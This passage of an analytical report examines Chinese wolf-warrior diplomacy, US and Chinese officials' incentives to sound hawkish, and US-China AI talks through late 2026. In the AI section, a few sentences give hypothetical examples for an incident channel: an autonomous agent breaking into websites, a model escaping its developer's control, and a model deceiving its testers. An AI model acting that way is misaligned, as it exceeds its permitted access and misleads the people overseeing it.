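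All these results come from surveys. None shows that a Chinese leader made or refused a concession because of public opinion, and a change of a few points in approval may not matter to a government that holds no competitive elections.

### Harsh words in place of harsh action

Analysts often treat fierce rhetoric as a step toward conflict, since each threat makes it harder to retreat. The experiments support that view for explicit threats, but they also suggest that vague tough talk can make restraint easier by giving the public some of the satisfaction of a strong response without the government having to act.

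China's behaviour in past crises fits this fairly well. In *When and How China De-escalates in Crises*, Tønnesson (2023) looked at three decades of crises in the South China Sea and elsewhere. He argues that China tends to back down, amid heavy rhetoric, when it risks a major conflict, and to push forward when it expects little resistance. But he studied how states behaved, so he cannot show that the rhetoric made the retreats acceptable at home.

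Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022 shows how vague warnings can fail. Chinese officials had said that the army would not "sit idly by", and some nationalist commentators had talked about stopping her plane. The official phrase was vague, but people took it as a promise. When she landed safely, many Chinese social media users complained that the government had done nothing. Beijing then held large military exercises around the island, but the complaints may not have caused them, since it had probably planned some response anyway.

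An individual diplomat has no army, so almost anything he says is bluster, and he can win public approval without having to follow through. But his government may have to deal with the expectations he has raised. This gives his superiors a reason to control what he says on serious matters, and may explain why they tolerate insults more readily than specific threats.

### The effect on foreigners

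Wolf-warrior diplomacy would need no domestic explanation if it won friends abroad. In *When does public diplomacy work?*, Mattingly and Sundquist (2022) tested whether it does, using real tweets by Chinese officials in an experiment with 4,677 people in India. One group read friendly messages, including some about Chinese pandemic aid. Several were by Sun Weidong, then ambassador to India, whom Beijing removed as vice foreign minister in 2026. A second group read tweets by Zhao and the foreign ministry that portrayed the United States as a threat to world peace. A third read tweets about entertainment.

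In the first round, in early May 2020, the friendly tweets improved opinions of China by roughly a tenth of a standard deviation, a small gain for very little money. The tweets attacking the United States had almost no effect on opinions of either country. On the night of 15 June, Chinese and Indian soldiers fought on their disputed border and at least 20 Indians died. Mattingly and Sundquist began a second round within about three days. The friendly tweets still improved opinions of China, but people who read the hostile ones now thought worse of the Chinese people and better of Americans.

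The second result is less certain because the researchers had not planned for a border clash and treat that part of the analysis as exploratory. Their respondents were also young and answered in English, so they resembled India's Twitter users more than its general population. But these were the people the tweets were most likely to reach, and the attacks on the United States did not persuade them.

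India has its own dispute with China, so other countries may react differently. *Evaluating the Impact of China's "Wolf Warrior Diplomacy" in East Asia* (2026) applies the experimental approach to East Asia, where several governments also have territorial disputes with Beijing but depend heavily on trade with it.

Offensive tweets from official Chinese accounts spread further than others, according to Guo and Qin (2024) in *Wolf Warrior Spreads Superior*. They collected 482,119 tweets that 20 influential official accounts posted between 2010 and 2021, used software to detect offensive language, and counted retweets, adjusting for each account's popularity. Humorous tweets and those with more information also spread further, so a diplomat who wanted an audience could attract one without being offensive.

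People may retweet a message because they admire it or because it appalls them, so Guo and Qin's result doesn't contradict the Indian experiment. A diplomat who reports his retweets to Beijing can truthfully say that his message is spreading, even if it is making China less popular. This complicates the argument that wolf warriors must be performing for people at home because they fail abroad, since some of them may have believed they were succeeding.

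Public anger in China has a similar mixed effect on foreign experts. In *Chinese Nationalism, PRC Resolve, and Crisis Escalation*, Chubb (2024) surveyed 799 specialists from the Indo-Pacific and beyond about imaginary crises involving their own countries. He compared their views before and after Beijing issued a public threat, led a wave of online outrage and allowed demonstrations. Afterwards, the experts thought China much more likely to use force or economic punishment and less likely to back down, but the policies they favoured generally moved against Beijing's interests.

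### Can Beijing turn the anger on and off?

The Chinese officials who warn foreigners about an angry public serve a Party with extensive means of controlling public opinion, as Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific* points out. Scholars disagree about whether popular nationalism drives policy or the Party's propaganda system manipulates opinion, two views described in the Asan Forum's *Domestic Factors in China's International Relations Discourse*.

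Beijing can suppress a good deal of nationalist pressure. In 2020, retired officers and other commentators called for China to seize Taiwan while the United States was struggling with Covid-19, and the government resisted their calls. In *Nationalism in China is running high. Here's how Beijing reins it in* (Good Authority, 2020), Quek noted that the government can stop protests early, warn internet users against "spreading rumors" and redirect public discussion.

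The Chinese public also appears less warlike than online comments suggest. Quek and his collaborators surveyed 1,485 people in a sample matched to the census. Seventy per cent said that avoiding war should be the most important principle of Chinese foreign policy, and only 12 per cent disagreed. Respondents ranked military strength below welfare, education and reducing inequality. Quek warns that these results do not rule out public support for using force over Taiwan. They do suggest that the internet users who call diplomats traitors are not typical, though they are the ones diplomats are likely to notice.

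The government can also persuade the public, within limits. In national experiments reported in *Managing Nationalism*, Quek and Chan (2025) found that the government's usual arguments made citizens more willing to cooperate with a foreign rival, though they did not always change how citizens felt about that rival. The arguments were less effective with very patriotic citizens, unless those citizens could clearly see that the government was trying to persuade them. *Harnessing the Masses*, a dissertation on Chinese opinion during international conflicts, cautions against exaggerating the state's influence. Citizens make their own calculations, and their support for hawkish policies can fade as well as grow.

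In a 2026 RUSI commentary on the return of the wolf warriors, Vaucher argues that the harsh language toward Japan in November 2025, including Xue Jian's post, gave relief to a foreign-policy system under intense political pressure. He contrasts the confident tone abroad with the purge of the military at home. If he is right, such outbursts roughly indicate how constrained officials feel inside China.

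A Chinese government worried about anti-Japanese feeling could have played the dispute down. Chinese media instead circulated the footage of Liu Jinsong and the Japanese diplomat, which was likely to excite nationalists. This seems to count against the argument that the pressure came from the public. But a government that stirs up anger does not always want a fight. *Authoritarian propaganda campaigns on foreign affairs* considers four reasons why authoritarian governments publicise crises at home: to mobilise people, threaten foreigners, divert attention or pacify the public. Footage of a diplomat standing up to Japan might pacify the public by satisfying them.

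Vaucher seems to mean mainly pressure within the political system, which censoring the public would not remove. An official frightened by purges may want to prove his loyalty whatever people are saying on Weibo. This explanation is difficult to test, because the Japanese prime minister's remarks on Taiwan might have made a Chinese government with no internal troubles just as angry. The best test would be whether diplomats also become harsher during purges when no foreign government has provoked them.

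An American negotiator who is told that the Chinese public would never accept a deal can learn more from what censors and state media are doing than from the number of angry posts. If state media are promoting the anger, Beijing has at least partly chosen the constraint it is complaining about. The constraint may still be real, because people who have spent weeks reading that a concession would be shameful will not all change their minds when the government does.

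## How American incentives compare

American officials who deal with China also have reasons to avoid looking weak, but they answer to more people than Chinese officials do, and those people often disagree. State Department boards decide which career diplomats advance. Ambassadors and assistant secretaries need a presidential nomination and Senate confirmation, and members of Congress have to win elections. Staff of the National Security Council (NSC), the White House body that coordinates foreign policy, don't need Senate confirmation and stay only as long as the president wants them. They are the closest American equivalent to Chinese cadres, whose careers also depend on a few people above them.

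### Hearings, letters and leaks

A nominee who sounds warm toward Beijing gives senators an easy reason to vote no. Nicholas Burns, President Biden's choice for ambassador to China, told his confirmation hearing in October 2021 that China was committing genocide in Xinjiang and had been an aggressor toward India and several other neighbours. Marco Rubio, then a senator, still held up the nomination, arguing that Burns did not understand the threat from the Chinese Communist Party. The Senate confirmed Burns by 75 votes to 18 that December. His tough testimony may have helped, but it did not satisfy one of the Senate's best-known China hawks. (Hawks favour pressure and confrontation, while doves favour cooperation and compromise.)

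Congressional committees can also summon serving officials and demand their documents, and they use leaks to decide what to ask for. In May 2023, Reuters reported on internal State Department emails from the weeks after a Chinese spy balloon crossed the United States. The department had postponed sanctions and export controls to limit the damage to relations. One email came from Rick Waters, who ran the department's China office and was passing on guidance from the secretary of state. Republicans in Congress attacked the delay, and within weeks news emerged that Waters was leaving his post. As in many of the Chinese cases, nobody showed why he lost the job, but the complaint against the policy was at least public.

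In the 1950s, the State Department forced out several of its leading China specialists, including John Service and John Paton Davies, after politicians blamed them for the Communist victory in China.

### Do China experts sound tougher than they are?

In *Under Pressure*, Cerny and Truex (2024) tried to measure how much career worries change what Americans say about China. In 2023, they emailed a survey to 7,841 people at 102 think tanks and similar organisations, and 495 took it (6.3 per cent). Only 3 per cent of respondents worked for the government at the time, although 43 per cent had some government experience. The study therefore mostly covers people who advise officials or hope to become one. The researchers also interviewed 55 foreign-policy professionals.

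About 22 per cent of survey respondents said that they or their colleagues had felt social pressure to express certain views on China policy. Of the 75 examples respondents described, 60 involved pressure to be more hawkish. Among the quarter of respondents with the least confrontational views, 34 per cent reported pressure, compared with 16 per cent of the quarter with the most confrontational views.

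The survey also included an experiment in which a random half of the respondents had to type their names before answering, while the rest stayed anonymous. If people exaggerate their toughness to protect their reputations, those who gave their names should sound tougher. In the full sample, giving a name made little difference. Among people who reported pressure, however, those who gave their names were more likely to call China an enemy and to say that the United States must act fast to contain it. The differences were roughly a quarter to half a point on a five-point scale.

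This is weaker evidence than an effect in the full sample would have been. The researchers treat the subgroup results as exploratory, and they asked about pressure at the end of the survey, so having to give a name may have affected who reported it. Some people also quit when asked for their names. At most, the experiment suggests that a minority of professionals sound tougher when they can be identified, even if only two academics will know who they are.

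The interviews show more clearly how career ambitions might matter. People who wanted to serve in government chose their words more carefully than those who had given up on it. Senior colleagues told younger ones to watch their reputations, and one respondent had heard a warning about looking like a "panda-hugger". Those close to retirement felt little pressure. The experiment did not confirm this age difference, since having to give their names did not lead junior people to toughen their answers more than others.

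Few interviewees admitted to stating views they did not hold. More often, they opened with the threat from China and then slipped in a milder proposal, a habit that Cerny and Truex call "discourse mirroring". One interviewee compared it to marriage, where you acknowledge what your spouse has said before you disagree. Some avoided the word "engagement". Yet at least three-quarters of the anonymous respondents agreed that the United States should cooperate with China on shared concerns, and only about 3 per cent wanted the president to declare a new Cold War.

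Neither Cerny and Truex nor Mattes and Weeks, whose experiments on American voters come up below, followed officials' careers, so their research can't show whether tough people get better jobs. The only evidence that toughness toward China earns American officials promotion is therefore individual cases and what people in the field believe. The evidence on Chinese promotions is better, although it doesn't measure toughness.

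A minority of those interviewed or surveyed had felt pressure in the other direction. Some remembered the years when Washington favoured free trade with China and hawks were outsiders. Others worked in global development, where colleagues expected them to support cooperation. People seem to feel pressure to adopt whatever view prevails in their institution.

### Rules on foreign contacts

American officials with security clearances must report close foreign contacts, and the government can deny a clearance to people whose ties abroad might expose them to pressure. For years, the State Department also barred some diplomats from working on countries where they had family connections. In 2023, Antony Blinken announced that the department would end the practice, after complaints that it treated Asian American employees as suspect.

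The rules for US government personnel in China have since become stricter. In January 2025, shortly before he left Beijing, Burns banned them from romantic or sexual relationships with Chinese citizens. The ban also covers family members and contractors with security clearances, according to an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *U.S. bans government personnel in China from romantic or sexual relations* (2025). The report cites four people with direct knowledge of the confidential directive. A narrower rule from the previous summer had covered relationships with Chinese guards and other support staff at the embassy and consulates (Korea Times, 2025).

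Straight Arrow News' *US government employees banned from relationships with Chinese citizens* reports that anyone who breaks the new rule must leave China immediately, and that members of Congress had thought the old rules ineffective. Rediff's *No Pyaar, No Sex* says that people already in a relationship can apply for an exemption and that the ban does not cover Americans posted outside China.

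The ban resembles the Chinese rules on meeting foreigners, but the known American penalty is much lighter. An American who breaks the ban loses his posting in China, while the journalist Dong Yuyu was sentenced to seven years in prison. The United States also imprisons people who give secrets to China, but American officials can have lunch with a Chinese diplomat and report it afterwards.

Some people face more suspicion than others. Several Chinese Americans told Cerny and Truex that they worried about people questioning their loyalty, and one interviewee had received death threats over views on China policy. The case of Alex Wong suggests that a hawkish record does not always protect against this suspicion.

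### The China hawks in Trump's second term

The usual view that everyone in Washington competes to be tough on China fits the years Cerny and Truex studied much better than it fits 2025 and 2026, when several hawks lost their jobs and others stopped criticising the president in public.

The dismissals began with a general test of loyalty. In January 2025, Trump's national security adviser, Mike Waltz, sent about 160 career staff home while the administration checked whether the National Security Council was in line with the president's agenda (Fortune, *Trump staff sends 160 national security aides home*, 2025). In early April, the right-wing activist Laura Loomer met Trump and complained about officials she considered disloyal, and the White House then fired several of them.

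The best-known China hawk among them was David Feith, who ran technology policy at the NSC. The Wire China's *David Feith on Trump 1.0 vs. Trump 2.0 and China* (2026) says he played an important part in making US policy more hawkish during Trump's first term. The others named in Jewish Insider's *Top NSC staffers forced out after Trump meeting with Laura Loomer* (2025) worked on intelligence, international organisations and relations with Congress.

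Loomer's stated complaint was that these were "disloyal people". An article on the digital newsstand Magzter points out that her demands also suited the "restrainers", a faction that wants to remove officials it thinks could provoke a war with China. That may have counted against Feith, but it doesn't explain why the White House fired people who worked on other subjects. One of the fired officials, writing in Lawfare, describes a purge driven by fear of hidden enemies in the bureaucracy, although the victims were conservative Republicans with long careers in national security.

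Waltz and his deputy, Alex Wong, both considered hawks, lost their posts on 1 May. Waltz had accidentally added a journalist to a private chat about American strikes in Yemen. Trump said he would nominate Waltz as ambassador to the United Nations, OPB (2025) reports. Loomer had attacked Wong, suggesting that a "China link" lay behind the leak and drawing attention to his wife's Chinese heritage. NextShark's *Deputy national security adviser Alex Wong ousted amid MAGA pressure campaign* says that many of her claims lacked evidence, and that some reports blamed the removals on mishandled classified information and internal tensions. Ivan Kanapathy, the NSC's senior director for Asia, kept his job that spring, but he was weaker after Loomer accused him of having worked with Trump's critics, according to an analysis reposted by Gonzalo Raffo InfoNews (2025).

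None of these officials is documented to have lost his job for being too tough on China. As with the removals in Beijing, the stated reasons may not be the real ones, but the evidence suggests that loyalty and carelessness mattered more than policy. Rubio was as hawkish as any of them, yet he became secretary of state and then also took over the NSC from Waltz. USCNPM's *With Musk Out, the White House Belongs to the Hawks* argued in mid-2025 that his influence was growing and would help his effort to revoke Chinese students' visas.

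Policy still moved away from the hawks. In October 2025, American and Chinese negotiators agreed on a trade framework in Kuala Lumpur, days before Trump met Xi in South Korea. Smith (2025) reported in *Trump is poised to end Washington's Decade of the China Hawks* that many hawks were privately dismayed but stayed quiet in public. Some blamed the technology industry's influence as well as Trump's wish for a deal, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Hawks Grow Queasy Over Trump's Push for Deals With Beijing* (2025).

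In December, Trump allowed Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to sell powerful chips to China. By the following spring, The Wire China found few new restrictions on China beyond tariffs. In May 2026, Nvidia's chief executive flew to Beijing with Trump for the summit with Xi. An article that Sarkariforms republished said that nobody left in the White House would have argued against such changes.

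After these decisions, an official inside the administration could not attack the chip sales without attacking the president. Outsiders could speak more freely. Matthew Pottinger, who helped design Trump's first-term China policy, called some of the president's decisions "baffling", and the Republican congressman John Moolenaar warned that the chips would strengthen China's military, as Responsible Statecraft reported. Smith thinks people who wanted to do business with the administration had reason to stay quiet, but his piece is an opinion column and gives no figure for how many did.

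Trump's language remained harsh at times. In September 2025, a few weeks before the trade framework, he publicly accused Xi of conspiring against the United States with Vladimir Putin and Kim Jong Un. Smith sees this as confrontation meant for the audience at home while Trump slowly backed down. In Truthdig's *Trump vs. His China Hawks*, the political scientist John Mearsheimer argues almost the reverse, that Trump's language has softened while policy has hardly changed. Mearsheimer has a good case on military deployments in East Asia, but his argument is much harder to defend on chips.

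### How voters judge a peace offer

The fear of looking soft also affects presidents. Mattes and Weeks (2019), in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, used survey experiments to examine the old saying that only Nixon, a lifelong anti-communist, could go to China. In spring 2017, 1,200 American adults read about an imaginary president in 2027 who faced a tense dispute with China in the Arctic. The story described him as a hawk or a dove and as a Democrat or a Republican, with each detail assigned at random. He withdrew troops and cancelled military exercises in half of the versions and changed nothing in the rest.

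Respondents disliked the conciliatory gesture whether a dove or a hawk made it. Compared with changing nothing, it raised disapproval of a dove by 35.4 percentage points and of a hawk by 12. Mattes and Weeks (2018) give two reasons for the gap of about 23 points. People were more confident that a peace offer served the national interest if it came from a hawk, and they took the offer as a sign that the hawk was really a moderate.

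The researchers then told people how China had responded. If China took advantage of the gesture, both kinds of president lost support, but the dove lost more. If China's response was friendly, the hawk's approval rose, while the dove still lost support for having made the gesture.

A dove who expects this reaction has a strong reason not to make an offer, but the experiment cannot show that real presidents hold back. It concerned an imaginary president and a visible military withdrawal. A technical agreement that few voters notice might do a dove much less political damage. Public opinion may also have changed since 2017. An article in Responsible Statecraft, which favours a more restrained foreign policy, argues that Americans have grown sceptical of warnings about China and want practical coexistence.

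There is little evidence that American officials hold back particular offers. The closest example in the sources is from 2020. According to AJOT's *China Consulate Fight Shows Trump's Hardliners Are in Charge*, colleagues ignored even moderate voices in meetings, and Vice President Mike Pence rejected the idea of acting as a back channel to Beijing. But he may not have had any offer to pass on. The habits that Cerny and Truex describe suggest a milder effect, in which officials still propose cooperative ideas but present them as ways to compete with China.

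### The two systems side by side

| | American officials | Chinese officials |
|---|---|---|
| Number of judges | Many: president, superiors, Senate, committees, press and voters | Few: Party superiors and the inspectors who work for them |
| Visibility | High, through hearings, leaks and open criticism | Public words are visible, but reasons for promotion or removal seldom are |
| Exit options | Universities, think tanks, companies, media and elected office | Few that the Party does not control or influence |
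| Severity of penalty | Usually a blocked nomination or a lost clearance or job | From a quiet posting to expulsion from the Party or prison |
| Leader's power to give cover | Strong in the White House, limited in Congress, and gone when the president leaves office | Strong across the system while the leader's line lasts |

Many people influence an American official's career, which can help or hurt him. If he offends Congress, he may keep the president's support, and if the president dismisses him, a think tank that liked his views may hire him. But a single hostile senator can delay his appointment even if everyone else approves. A Chinese official has fewer people to satisfy, but no one else can protect his career if they turn against him.

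The dismissals of 2025 showed the difference in exit options. One fired NSC official published his own account of the purge, and Feith kept discussing the administration's China policy in the press. China's foreign ministry, by contrast, eventually removed Qin Gang's name from its list of former ministers. An American official who believes in a concession therefore has less to lose by risking his job for it, although an ambitious one may still value the job enough to stay quiet.

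Trump could protect the officials who carried out his chip decision, but he could not stop Moolenaar from attacking it, and a later president could reverse it. Xi can protect a negotiator from almost anyone else in the Chinese system, so a Chinese official gains more from the leader's approval than an American official does, and faces much more danger when negotiating without it.

### How each side's hawks use the other's words

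Harsh Chinese language helps American hawks because they can quote it. Americans who want talks then have to explain why a government that speaks this way would keep its promises. *Trump wants a deal with the Taliban* (Good Authority, 2020) describes a follow-up experiment with 1,455 Americans in November 2019, in which Mattes and Weeks found signs of this problem. Respondents generally disapproved more of reconciliation when the foreign leader was a hawk, because they did not trust the other country to keep the bargain. The experiment was about leaders, and a rude ambassador would presumably have a smaller effect, but a Chinese diplomat trying to impress his superiors could still make a deal harder for the Americans who want one.

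American habits can mislead Chinese readers in a similar way. When an American expert opens with the threat from China to win a hearing for a milder idea, a Chinese analyst can easily quote only the opening. Michael Cerny warned in The Wire China that shared confrontational language may make people seem more confrontational than they are. Only about a third of the anonymous respondents in his survey agreed that the United States must act fast to contain China. A reader who relied on congressional hearings would probably guess a much higher share, and could use that guess in Beijing to argue that concessions are pointless.

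At the Alaska talks in March 2021, Blinken opened in front of the cameras by criticising China's conduct in Xinjiang, Hong Kong and Taiwan, and Yang Jiechi answered with a public lecture. Both delegations could then tell their critics at home that they had stood up to an insult.

But harsh words do not always set off this reaction. Gueorguiev's *Understanding Hawkishness in Chinese Public Opinion* found that pessimism about cooperation with the United States reflects conditions inside China more than foreign pressure. If he is right, politer Americans would not necessarily make the Chinese public more willing to cooperate. Leaders who want a deal can also ignore insults. On 23 October 2025, Scott Bessent seemed to take credit on American television for getting Li Chenggang fired, when Li had only left his WTO post. Li was still leading the Chinese side in Kuala Lumpur, and the two governments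 announced their framework within days.

American career incentives resemble Chinese ones most closely for officials who serve at the president's pleasure. Trump's NSC staff, like Chinese diplomats, had more to gain from following their leader's current line than from being consistently tough. The resemblance is weaker for members of Congress and outside experts, who can oppose the president and keep their careers.

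The comparison with Chinese incentives may fail altogether when a leader wants to make peace. Goldfien (2025), in *To Agree or Not to Agree*, argues that hawks are better placed to make peace in democracies because voters know less than their leaders and trust a hawk who says the time is right. An autocrat has less need to persuade the public, so a dovish autocrat can act on his wish for peace. Goldfien's examples of a democratic hawk paired with an autocratic dove are Ronald Reagan with Mikhail Gorbachev, and Israel's Menachem Begin with Egypt's Anwar Sadat, who carried on even as his foreign ministers resigned. Two successes cannot show how often such pairs fail, and Nixon's opening to China fits only the part of the theory about hawks, since few people would call Mao a dove.

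Goldfien also thinks that a hawkish reputation does little to help an autocrat persuade the elites around him, because they usually know enough about foreign affairs to judge a deal themselves. His theory is about leaders, but the same reasoning would apply to a Chinese negotiator. Years of wolf-warrior talk might prove his loyalty, but would not persuade well-informed superiors that a concession to the United States was wise.

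## What China has agreed to and refused in AI talks with the United States

In AI talks with the United States, China has so far agreed to general statements and more meetings. The most practical result is a planned channel for warning each other about AI incidents, which the two governments announced in September 2026. Neither has published any limit on its AI systems that the other could check. China's outright refusals are hard to identify because the governments rarely disclose their requests, and some commitments may be missing because Washington did not want them either.

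### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in California in November 2023 to start government talks on AI. The two delegations met once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Yang Tao, who ran the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation, which reportedly included people from the planning commission, the science and industry ministries and the cyberspace regulator. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation, which also included Commerce Department officials.

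The two governments published separate summaries instead of a joint statement. The White House called the talks candid and constructive, and said the Americans had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. China's foreign ministry also called the exchange constructive, but said China had protested against American restrictions on its AI industry and wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for global AI governance. China therefore agreed to meet and to describe its views and policies in general terms. The two sides held no second round before Biden left office.

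On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. American officials had been asking for this publicly since at least that May, by which time the United States, Britain and France had made the same commitment. In the record, this is the closest China has come to accepting a limit on AI at Washington's request.

The limit was also easy to accept. No government is known to want a machine to decide on nuclear war, and Chinese leaders have always kept tight personal control over their nuclear weapons. The statement did not cover AI in early-warning systems, intelligence analysis or advice to commanders, any of which could influence a human's decision. It gave neither side a way to check the other's compliance.

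### What the leaders agreed in September 2026

Under Trump, trade negotiators took over the AI talks. The May 2026 summit in Beijing provided for a board of trade and a board of investment. On 20 September, economic officials preparing for Xi's visit to Washington also discussed a channel for AI concerns, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026).

Four days later, China's commerce ministry announced that Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had led a first AI dialogue. The ministry's statement, carried in National Business Daily's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下，双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026), places the dialogue within the existing trade consultations. He Lifeng sits on the Politburo, several ranks above Yang Tao, so American negotiators now had a counterpart with far more authority, though his field was the economy and he was also negotiating over tariffs.

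Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. According to China's account in Xinhua's bulletin *Urgent* (2026), the two governments would establish a dialogue to exchange views on AI-related risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents.

The White House announced the same two things, calling the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue" and saying the next exchange would take place by November 2026. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Beijing continued to call the talks the China-U.S. AI Dialogue.

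The incident channel is the more promising half because using it would give the other side information. But InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek account of the White House announcement, points out that the announcement gives no starting date and does not define which incidents qualify or what each side would have to share. A government could therefore stay silent about a serious accident without breaking the agreement as written.

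In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger for using the channel would be an autonomous AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. Each government would first have to make its companies report such incidents, and then the two would have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. He also expected the channel to need technical staff. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

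How much China has conceded depends on these details. It gives away almost nothing by agreeing to a phone line that nobody has to use. A requirement to report that a Chinese model has escaped its developer's control would be a larger concession, because each report would be an admission and might tell Americans something about what the model can do.

Beijing presented the agreement as part of its wider diplomacy. On 28 September, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" for global AI governance and repeated that the United Nations should have the central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. Bessent listed more specific possible subjects, including AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups.

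Washington also had reservations. According to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026), Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thought the summit's limited results might be close to the most the relationship would allow.

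### Did the November exchange take place?

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the two governments expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Exchanging test methods would go beyond the Geneva talks because it would involve technical information. However, Bessent was describing a plan and speaking only for the United States.

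A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not say who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

Only *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), in Taiwan's United Daily News, gave a specific date for the meeting. It reported that the two sides had formally confirmed the 27th and that preparations were under way through the trade consultations, but it cited no announcement. The caption to Abiri's commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), in Caixin on 24 November, still gave only the month.

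By early December, neither government appeared to have announced that the exchange had happened. No leader of a Chinese delegation has been confirmed, and no result is known. He Lifeng led the September session, and the use of the trade channel makes him or a subordinate a likely choice to lead the next one, though this is an inference.

The silence is a little surprising because the two governments have publicised similar meetings. The commerce ministry announced the new trade council's first meeting, held by video link, the day after it took place, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first meeting of trade council*. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) gives dates for the military talks, which are separate from the AI channel: a meeting on crisis communications in Washington on 2 and 3 November and one on maritime safety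 in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November.

The AI exchange may have been delayed or taken place quietly, or the governments may have counted the conversations around that month's summit as the promised exchange. Meanwhile, on 16 November, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. There is no evidence that Beijing delayed the AI talks in response, but the same Chinese negotiators were handling both subjects.

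### The Shenzhen meeting and military AI

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on a rule for military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying first that humans should always be involved in military decisions the technology makes, and then that no "major military operation" should be launched without a human being involved. The second version would leave smaller operations to machines.

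China's published account is even vaguer. According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, the foreign ministry said the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, but mentioned no specific limits on military systems. Xi may have agreed to Bessent's version at the meeting. Until Beijing confirms that, the safer reading is that China repeated a general principle and an American official described it as a military agreement.

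The Lima statement called for human *control* over a particular decision, while Bessent spoke of human *involvement*, a looser standard, in a much larger set of decisions. An officer who approves a list of targets without time to examine it is involved, but he hardly controls the outcome. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

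The table sorts the four results by what China gave.

| Result | Words | Contact | Information | Limits | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Views on AI risk | One meeting | General account of Chinese policy | None | None |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over nuclear use | None new | None | Political commitment on nuclear decisions | None |
| Washington, September 2026 | Willingness to discuss risks and benefits | Dialogue and planned incident channel | Promised, with no terms published | None | None |
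| Shenzhen, November 2026 | AI should stay under human control | More AI cooperation promised | None published | Human role in major operations, on Bessent's account only | None |

The United States gave roughly the same things in each case. China has also wanted relief from controls on advanced chips, which Washington would not give. It protested about the controls in Geneva, and on 13 November 2026 Wang Yi again combined a call for AI cooperation with a complaint about treating technology as a security issue, according to VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026).

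### Which Chinese bodies could promise more

No single Chinese ministry is in charge of AI. An American who wants a particular promise has to work out who could keep it.

| Body | Main role in AI | What it could plausibly offer |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign ministry, North American and Oceanian department | Manages relations with Washington and led the Geneva talks | Meetings and agreed wording |
| Foreign ministry, arms control department | Handles military AI and much of China's UN work on AI | Positions on weapons, within the military's limits |
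| Commerce ministry and He Lifeng's trade team | Trade talks and export controls | Deals that combine AI with trade |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Regulates public AI services | Incident reports from companies, and rules that bind them |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Industrial policy and technical standards | Shared standards and help from industry |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Research policy and ethics rules | Research exchanges |
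| National Development and Reform Commission | Economic planning, including the spread of AI | Support for commitments that affect investment |
| Central Military Commission and the armed forces | Military systems | Limits on military AI, and notice of military incidents |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | Links research institutions that work on AI safety | Test methods and joint research |

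The Cyberspace Administration probably has the most useful information for an incident channel. It registers many of the chatbots that companies offer to the public, and since November 2025 its rules have required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents, in some cases within an hour. That gives China part of the domestic reporting system that Triolo thinks each side needs. But the rules cover cybersecurity, so a model that deceives its testers in a laboratory might not count as an incident.

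He Lifeng doesn't run the Cyberspace Administration, which answers to a Party commission chaired by Xi, and he has no authority over the armed forces. His team could agree that a channel should exist, but would need the Cyberspace Administration's cooperation to make it work and the Central Military Commission's to handle a military incident. Xi also chairs the Central Military Commission, so he is the one who can settle disagreements between Chinese agencies over military AI.

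Other agencies have reason to be wary of limits because their job is to promote AI. In December 2026, the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa reported on an industry ministry press conference about "AI Plus", the government's campaign to spread AI through the economy. The ministry put the core AI industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan (about $179 billion) and over 6,600 companies, and promised more work on high-performance chips and basic algorithms. An official responsible for that work may welcome shared technical standards but still object to a cap on computing power.

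The safety association, which China launched in early 2025 as a counterpart to other governments' AI safety institutes, has the opposite problem. Its members include researchers at Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory who know how to test models, so it would be a natural partner for the exchange of test methods that Bessent described. But it can't speak for the state or order a company to withhold a model.

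China's foreign and commerce ministries describe the dialogue differently. The foreign ministry's Guo Jiakun called it an "intergovernmental dialogue" and connected it with the United Nations, while the commerce ministry treats it as one item in the trade consultations. This does not necessarily mean that the ministries disagree, but it leaves unclear which of them would do the follow-up work. An American official could waste months negotiating details with the wrong one.

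### What China accepts from other countries

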